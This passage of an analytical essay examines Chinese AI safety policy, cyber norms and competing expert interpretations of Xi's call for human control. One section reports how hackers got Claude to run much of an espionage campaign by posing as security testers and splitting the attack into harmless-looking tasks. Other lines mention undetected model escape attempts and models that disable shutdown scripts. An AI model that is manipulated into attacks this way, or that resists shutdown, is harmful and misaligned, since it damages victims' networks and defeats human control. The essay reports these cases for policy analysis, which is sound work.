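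| Conduct | 2015 understanding | UN infrastructure norm |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing an airliner's design to help a Chinese manufacturer | Breach | Not covered |
| Stealing navy personnel files | Not covered | Not covered |
| Salt Typhoon: collecting calls and phone records for intelligence | Not covered | Not covered, unless it disrupts the service |
| Volt Typhoon: keeping hidden access to a water company | Not covered | No clear breach until someone causes damage |
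| Cutting off a city's water in peacetime | Not covered | Breach |

Salt Typhoon was enormous, but intercepting foreigners' calls is normal work for intelligence agencies, including American ones. Volt Typhoon is more worrying because planting the means to shut down a water company has little value except as a threat or a weapon. Yet the norm covers damage, and the agencies reported only preparations for it. China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons had the same gap, since it would have allowed countries to develop the weapons they were banned from using.

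Beijing denies responsibility for both campaigns. In 2024 a Chinese state centre for computer viruses said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had invented the link to China to win bigger budgets. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 had made indirect, ambiguous remarks, which the Americans present took as an admission and as a warning about US support for Taiwan. China has never confirmed that interpretation.

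China also accuses the United States of hacking. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the US National Security Agency had hacked the centre that keeps China's official time, which power grids and banks rely on. Neither government has let independent investigators examine all its evidence.

### The AI-run campaign reported in 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to run much of an espionage campaign. It said with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They deceived the model by telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a security company and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90%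 of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Outside security researchers had doubts because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would help other companies look for the same hackers or check who they were. Some also questioned how independently the model had worked, since by Anthropic's own account it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Critics pointed out that Anthropic benefits if people believe that AI is powerful and that defenders need it too. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation and said that China opposes hacking.

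If Anthropic identified the right culprit, part of the Chinese state or one of its contractors gave an AI agent considerable freedom to attack foreign networks in September 2025. That same month, TC260 published the second edition of its safety framework, with a new principle on preventing loss of control. The campaign suggests that Beijing's calls for human control have not stopped its agencies or contractors from using agents in ways that safety researchers consider dangerous. It does not show that Beijing was insincere about preventing loss of control, because people still approved the important steps and the hacking team may never have read a document from a standards committee.

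The campaign may not have broken the 2015 promise either. Several victims were companies, but Anthropic did not show that anyone stole their secrets to help Chinese competitors.

### What an AI commitment would need

The understanding on commercial hacking had narrow terms, outsiders could observe some of the conduct, and Washington had a penalty ready. These features probably helped while it lasted. The table compares the understanding with the alert channel that China and the United States agreed on in 2026 and with a possible limit on training frontier models.

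| Condition | Commercial hacking, 2015 | AI alert channel | Limit on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow terms | Yes, in the same published words | Not yet; neither government has defined an incident | Possible, for instance a ceiling on calculations |
| Observable conduct | Partly; victims could find break-ins but rarely the purpose | Only if an incident affects someone outside the developer | Partly; outsiders can see a large data centre but not what it is training |
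| Credible penalty | Threatened sanctions | None announced | None announced |

One case is not enough to determine how much each feature contributed. Pressure probably mattered most, since the decline came after the first indictments but before the written terms. The narrow terms made agreement easier by letting both governments keep their military and political spying, but they left out some of the most dangerous conduct. An AI agreement limited to public releases would similarly leave testing uncovered.

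AI incidents would be harder to observe than cyber theft in at least one important way. A company that loses its secrets has a reason to call an investigator, who may work for several victims and notice a pattern. A model's failed escape attempt inside a Chinese laboratory has no outside victim, so nobody abroad would know to look for it. Published models are easier to check, as the foreign tests of Kimi K3 showed.

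Washington would also need a penalty that it could withhold if Beijing complied. In 2015 Xi could avoid sanctions by making the promise. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs on China for several reasons, so Beijing had less to gain by keeping its word on hacking. American chip controls would have the same weakness if used to punish China for breaking an AI agreement, because they are already in force. Washington could offer to relax some of them in return for inspections, but in November 2026 it tightened them instead.

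The penalty would matter less for some AI promises than for others. If China agreed to test whether its models obey a shutdown order, it would learn something useful about them and have little reason to cheat. A promise to train smaller models than its engineers could build would be more like the promise on hacking, because secretly breaking it could give Chinese companies an advantage.

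## How Western and Chinese analysts read the evidence

Specialists on Chinese AI policy disagree about which dangers of AI Beijing's leaders have in mind and how much a government has to do before its concern counts as serious, though few think Beijing ignores the dangers. Chinese experts disagree too, mainly over whether to prepare for catastrophe now or develop AI first.

### From a scientist's paper to Xi's speeches

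Matt Sheehan argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that Chinese concern was growing and had started with scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, who runs a major AI laboratory, co-authored a paper warning that if AI improved itself until it far surpassed humans, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without enough countermeasures. Gao had already led a Politburo study session on AI, and as of 2024 he was the only scientist to have done so.

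In September 2021 an expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Xi used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative two years later. Sheehan thinks experts' ideas normally reach leaders this way in China, where academics sit on government advisory bodies and company bosses are less able, or less eager, to shape public debate.

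Sheehan's other main argument rests on where the Third Plenum placed its July 2024 call for a system to oversee AI safety. The call comes after food and drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on emergencies and disasters, while the party dealt with AI-generated content in a different section. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, not chatbots that say politically unacceptable things. Carnegie Endowment (2024) analysts added that a study guide to the plenum, edited by Xi and three top advisers, also linked AI safety to national security.

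This is good evidence of the scale of harm the leaders had in mind, but not of what they thought would cause it. A passage on disasters could refer to a factory accident or a cyberattack as easily as to a runaway model. The follow-up texts didn't clarify the cause either. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in People's Daily called for research on "frontier safety technology".

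Sheehan told the China Media Project in 2024 that AI safety was "getting a hearing" among top leaders, who had come to see AI as a matter of national power. But that view also gives them more reason to keep building AI.

Brian Tse makes a similar case to Americans in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (Time, August 2025). He attacks the argument that the United States can neglect safety because China does. The journalist Derek Thompson writes in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that he often hears a related argument, that America can't slow down because China won't. Many of the people who make it begin by telling him they are not China experts.

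Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column republished by Jewish World Review. But papers don't restrain anyone, and in 2024 Sheehan found that most of this work came from universities and relatively little from the leading companies. Tse also works to bring Chinese and foreign experts together, so he has an interest in showing that cooperation is worth trying. Interviewed for *Chinese AI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he discussed shared red lines and emergency protocols as possible next steps.

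### What Sheehan and Singer want from talks

By July 2026, Sheehan had turned from asking whether Beijing was sincere to asking how Washington could find out. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own models safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did, and the two would share some testing methods. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, for example, he thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to use it.

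He doesn't expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously". But he thinks a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. This partly addresses the problem of insincere claims, since it is much easier to claim concern about a risk than to explain how one tests for it. However, Beijing could send knowledgeable experts who have no influence at home, and the Americans would then learn little about the government.

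Scott Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer argued in May 2026 that this had changed and that recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided", citing Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. Those tests show what the laboratory's researchers recognise, but the makeup of the next Chinese delegation will be better evidence of the government's view.

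Both men oppose trading chips for safety. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, which nobody will put into a concession made to please another country. He would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only a trade.

### Safe for whom?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project wrote in 2025 that Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark of Anthropic were too quick to see agreement between China and the West. He notes that ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments had contributed to the CAC's content standard for generative AI. He infers that these companies probably used "AI safety" in their pledge in much the same sense as the standard, which puts the party's political security first.

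Colville also looked at sample test questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped write. In these questions, human rights advocacy counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art counts as possible terrorism. He then asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Z.ai named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones.

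Sheehan's reading of the plenum partly answers this, because it suggests that the party itself distinguishes between content and public safety. A company can also hold both ideas of safety. Z.ai promised in Seoul to manage severe risks, and its chatbot denies that Taiwan had a "democratization process". Colville's evidence shows that a company must satisfy content requirements before it can launch a product, but it doesn't show that nobody in China cares about severe risks.

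His next argument is harder to answer. Some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments using AI to control what people read and think, so anyone who accepts such a list must count some of China's "safety" rules as part of the danger.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Channing Lee (2026) writes that Americans debate safety and speed, or how fast models should improve relative to people's ability to test them, while the tension in China is between speed and the party's control over information, data and social order. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. She notes that China's security and industrial agencies have far more power than its frontier-risk researchers, and that public military doctrine shows little sign of a lobby for restraint.

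In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati described a wider idea of control that is more about human judgement than censorship. A hospital could lose control in this sense if its doctors stopped checking the software.

Arcesati cautioned that this reading takes one essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, at face value. Four months later, the journal published a warning about AI with goals at odds with human expectations, which is much closer to what she had said was missing. Her caution was reasonable in July, but there is now stronger evidence of concern about AI disobeying humans.

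### Does concern grow as Chinese models improve?

Xiaomeng Lu thinks Beijing began to take model safety seriously once Chinese models approached the frontier. Kyle Chan's *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US* (2026) helps explain why it hadn't done so earlier. American companies fear that AI will soon speed up its own development until nobody can control the process. Chinese companies also work on self-improving AI, but they have fewer chips and are progressing more slowly, so they believe this acceleration is far away. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. Chan asks why policymakers would accept a slowdown if they don't see a crisis coming.

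Lu and Chan both think Beijing's concern rises as the danger gets closer, but they differ on how far it has risen. In July, Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift. In September, Chan saw only limited signs of one, including on cybersecurity, and thought officials still worried more about deepfakes, dependence on chatbots and unrest.

The dates weaken Lu's argument. Gao's paper and the ministry's norms appeared in 2021, and TC260 described power-seeking AI in 2024, when Chinese models were well behind. Lu could reply that scientists and standards committees are not the decision-makers she was describing. That reply is convincing for Gao's paper, but less so for Xi's 2023 initiative.

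Singer and Sheehan offer a rival explanation. They found that Beijing tightens control over AI whenever it feels strong, so they would expect stricter rules in 2026 even if nobody in the leadership feared runaway models. The content of the rules should help distinguish this explanation from Lu's. The July rules on companion apps fit a general tightening, while a mandatory test of whether agents obey an order to stop would fit Lu's theory better.

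Lu also sees a commercial motive, which complicates her theory. In 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state called for binding limits on AI. If people like these influence which models their countries adopt, better Chinese models would increase both Beijing's real concern and its incentive to advertise that concern.

### Stability without leaving the race

Kendra Schaefer sees less of a contradiction in Beijing's behaviour than most analysts do. She argues that Xi wants China to compete hard in AI, including through open source, but also wants stability, and that he will put both goals ahead of near-term gains. On her account, the state can promote open models while writing stricter rules for them.

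Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, describes a similar policy. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he says safeguards should depend on the specific risks that appear as the technology develops, rather than on a fixed balance between safety and innovation. He adds that innovation without safety could become "a potentially destructive force". Tying safeguards to specific risks is sensible as long as someone is looking for those risks, but China's required tests don't cover the worst ones.

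The weakness of Schaefer's reading is that almost any policy fits it, since looser rules can be explained as competition and tighter ones as protecting stability. But her prediction of more capability testing before release can be checked, because she expected it "in the immediate future". Three months later, no such rule was in force. Her defenders can fairly reply, for now, that a standard for agents is planned and that tests for severe risks are hard to write, though the CAC finished its generative AI rule in only three months in 2023.

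### Real experts, little power

Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest argued in AI Frontiers that Chinese specialists on severe AI risks are serious but have had little effect so far. After the Third Plenum, many observers expected China to create an institute that would test frontier models. China instead created CnAISDA, which Elmgren, Singer and Guest call more of an "engagement platform" than a supervision system. They warn that progress doesn't mean the level of concern is high, because China started from very little.

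They also say their view could change if CnAISDA took on work inside China, which they would count as stronger evidence that the leadership is focused on frontier risks. They would also watch whether developers keep their commitments.

Analysts who focus on CnAISDA may be watching the wrong organisation. If Zhou Bowen's working group at TC260 writes mandatory tests, the experts will have gained power without CnAISDA gaining any. The group hasn't published any such tests yet, so both sides of this argument could be right for now.

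Singer holds this view and also thinks that Beijing now recognises extreme risks. The two views are compatible because a government can recognise a danger long before it gives anyone the authority to deal with it.

### What Chinese scientists want done

Andrew Yao and Xue Lan have signed more demanding proposals than any Chinese agency has adopted. In an October 2023 paper, they joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in warning of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and calling on big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Because a third is a substantial expense, the proposal is more informative than a general warning, although the professors wouldn't have to pay it themselves. Concordia AI reported in 2024 that Chinese experts were discussing minimum levels of safety funding and red lines for AI.

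Zeng Yi signed the one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fu Ying has a more diplomatic role as the main public spokesperson for CnAISDA. Its founding document calls for an "inclusive" global framework that combines the UN with cooperation among national safety institutes, and for joint work to keep AI away from terrorists. She gives the scientists access to officials and foreigners that few of them would have alone.

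The newsletter Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reviewed the Chinese speeches and papers of three other senior scientists, who are less well known abroad.

Zhou Bowen says that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, forming a 45-degree line when graphed against each other. Logogram considers his plan for safe general AI a list of promising research areas with no detailed method.

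Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. He later said that it is better to build a stronger shield than to blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He wants investment in handling the risks to match the passion for development, but doubts that it will. His academy has published relatively little safety research.

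Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of rather stupid machines, though they had expected this to happen only once machines were as clever as humans. He was referring to neural networks that behave unpredictably. He also sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent. At the time, he worried about deepfake fraud but dismissed the danger of people using AI to make weapons.

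None of them sounds like a Foreign Ministry spokesman. Some of their ideas are vague, as Logogram complains, but officials trying to look responsible are unlikely to have told Huang to endorse a pause and then change his emphasis.

### Those who put development first

Chinese policy advisers worry about China falling behind, and often repeat an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes a group of advisers who see AI as the new engine of the economy. Ji Mo, an economist at DBS Bank, says AI can partly make up for an ageing population. Other academics and engineers increasingly question this enthusiasm.

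Gao Wen accepts the theory of catastrophic AI but does not treat the risk as urgent. At WAIC in 2024, three years after his paper, he called general AI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou urged a rapid shift of effort towards safety. Chan goes further, saying that existential risk is not part of Chinese tech culture and that company founders don't issue warnings like Altman's. Chan is broadly right about founders, but Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, signed a joint statement on red lines in Beijing in March 2024.

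The development argument's main fault is that it treats falling behind and losing control of AI as alternatives, when a country could catch up and then lose control. Supporters of the argument can answer that China is unlikely to have the first loss-of-control accident while American models are ahead, and that a poorer China would have fewer resources to deal with one.

### Those who see American safety talk as containment

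Chinese commentators used the September 2026 calls for a slowdown to attack American motives. Experts quoted in Qi's Global Times report *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the companies asking for restraint were still buying computing power, preparing to sell shares and launching models. A China Daily editorial, reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, argued that Washington had failed to stop China by limiting chips and was now trying to limit software.

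Scholars make the same case at more length. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, quoted in East View Press' *AI for Good*, argues that some Americans call Chinese AI a threat to justify containment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that three American administrations have all assumed that China is their chief rival in AI. In work published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where she is deputy director, she argues that pressure on Chinese models would backfire.

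Their suspicion has a basis, since Amodei combined his proposal with a call to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A Chinese official could conclude that the restrictions would never end, however cautious China became.

Bad motives don't make a warning false, so frontier models might be dangerous even if Anthropic would profit from a slowdown. Some of the same commentators accept this. Chinese experts quoted by Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, said that the winner of a race could not escape the risks either, and argued for cooperation that includes China on that basis. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre, considers AI safety one of the few areas where the two countries can still work together, if Washington changes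 its mindset.

Outside the state media, the reaction was milder. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance has also explained a proposal for a pause in neutral terms, saying that one laboratory would achieve little by stopping alone and that frontier laboratories in several countries would have to stop together under verification. Engineers' views were similarly mixed in early 2025, after Amodei wrote about DeepSeek. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reported that many thought he was partly right but had left out inconvenient facts.

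### How much can Chinese experts say?

China's public debate about AI is quiet, and Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes this to "control, not consent". Silence is therefore poor evidence of agreement. If no Chinese professor demands a halt to AI Plus, it may be because none wants one or because those who do are afraid to say so.

Experts can speak more freely when the leadership hasn't settled its position. Logogram thinks what they choose to say then reflects their real views to some extent, though a few may talk about safety to look like far-sighted scientists. It rejects the idea that they are performing for foreigners, because many of the speeches were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and weren't publicized abroad. This is a good answer to *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post from the early days of ChatGPT that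 dismissed one official guideline as "a PR statement" that nobody in China was discussing. The post may have been right about that guideline, but it doesn't explain years of domestic speeches.

| Who | Position | What to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | State Council adviser; chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms | Close to policy, so unlikely to oppose a settled decision in public |
| Gao Wen | Laboratory director who has briefed the Politburo | The same; he also builds AI |
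| Zhou Bowen | Head of a state-backed laboratory; chairs TC260's safety group | Gains influence and perhaps funding if safety becomes a priority |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister; CnAISDA's spokesperson | Speaks largely to foreigners, in terms Beijing can accept |
| Zhang Bo | Tsinghua professor; chief scientist of RealAI | His company sells AI security products |
| Li Yan | Researcher at a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security | Likely to share that ministry's focus on rivalry |

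An expert's statement is most informative when it goes beyond the official line. Yao and Xue's demand that a third of research budgets go to safety is one example. Li Yan's complaint that Americans are "overstretching" national security is less informative because Xi used almost the same expression in Shanghai.

Officials may also have reason to discourage frightening talk about AI. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, reports that fear of unemployment has risen sharply over the past two years, apparently reaching senior officials, and that the party is now also concerned about public anxiety. Officials who want to keep the public calm about jobs are unlikely to welcome televised debates about extinction.

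### When "serious" means different things

Better information could settle some of these disputes. Minutes of top officials' meetings would show whether they think self-improving AI is close. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. If other laboratories do the same, Chinese developers are more careful than their public record suggests.

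Other disputes would remain even if everyone had the same documents and agreed about every test that China requires, because analysts use different standards to judge whether China is serious. Sheehan looks for understanding of a risk and work on safeguards. Elmgren and his co-authors want action that reduces the risk, and Colville asks whether "safety" protects citizens or the party.

Western and Chinese analysts could also disagree about what a regulator should examine. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a visit by the podcast's host, reports that Americans ask what the most dangerous user could do with an open-weight model, while Chinese regulators look at the service built on it. This is partly because the biggest models are too large for an ordinary person to run at home. A teenager in distress, for example, will be using an app, and the regulator can control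 the company behind it.

That argument works well for companion apps but poorly for terrorists or foreign hackers, who can rent enough computers. The host thought each approach was partly right. He thought China was well below Zhou's 45-degree line, and the Chinese experts he met didn't much dispute this.

### One phrase and its explanations

Each of these readings can explain why Xi says that AI must be "always under human control", but each is also hard to reconcile with some other evidence on record.

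| Reading | Why Xi uses the phrase | What is hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Growing concern (Sheehan, Tse) | Scientists' warnings reached the leadership | Automatic export licences for open models, with no known safety test |
| Real experts, little power (Elmgren, Singer, Guest) | Leaders adopted the experts' words but gave them little authority | Zhou's appointment to lead work on safety standards |
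| The party's control (Colville, Lee) | "Human" control mainly means the party's | TC260's interest in models that disable shutdown scripts |
| Human judgement (Arcesati) | People should keep making decisions | The target of 90% adoption for devices and agents by 2030 |
| Concern follows capability (Lu) | Chinese models are now good enough to be dangerous | The phrase's appearance in 2021, before ChatGPT |
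| Stability and competition (Schaefer) | Xi wants fast growth without disorder | No mandatory capability tests months after the speech |
| Diplomatic positioning (the forum post) | It sounds responsible to foreigners | The Foreign Ministry's removal of "loss of control" from its summary of Xi's speech |

The history of the phrase weakens the last reading most, because a Chinese ministry's committee wrote it into norms for Chinese researchers two years before Xi presented it internationally. Sheehan's reading is the least affected, since he based it on that history. But the phrase is also vague enough for the security minister, a standards engineer and a diplomat to use it without agreeing on what it means, which may be why it has lasted.
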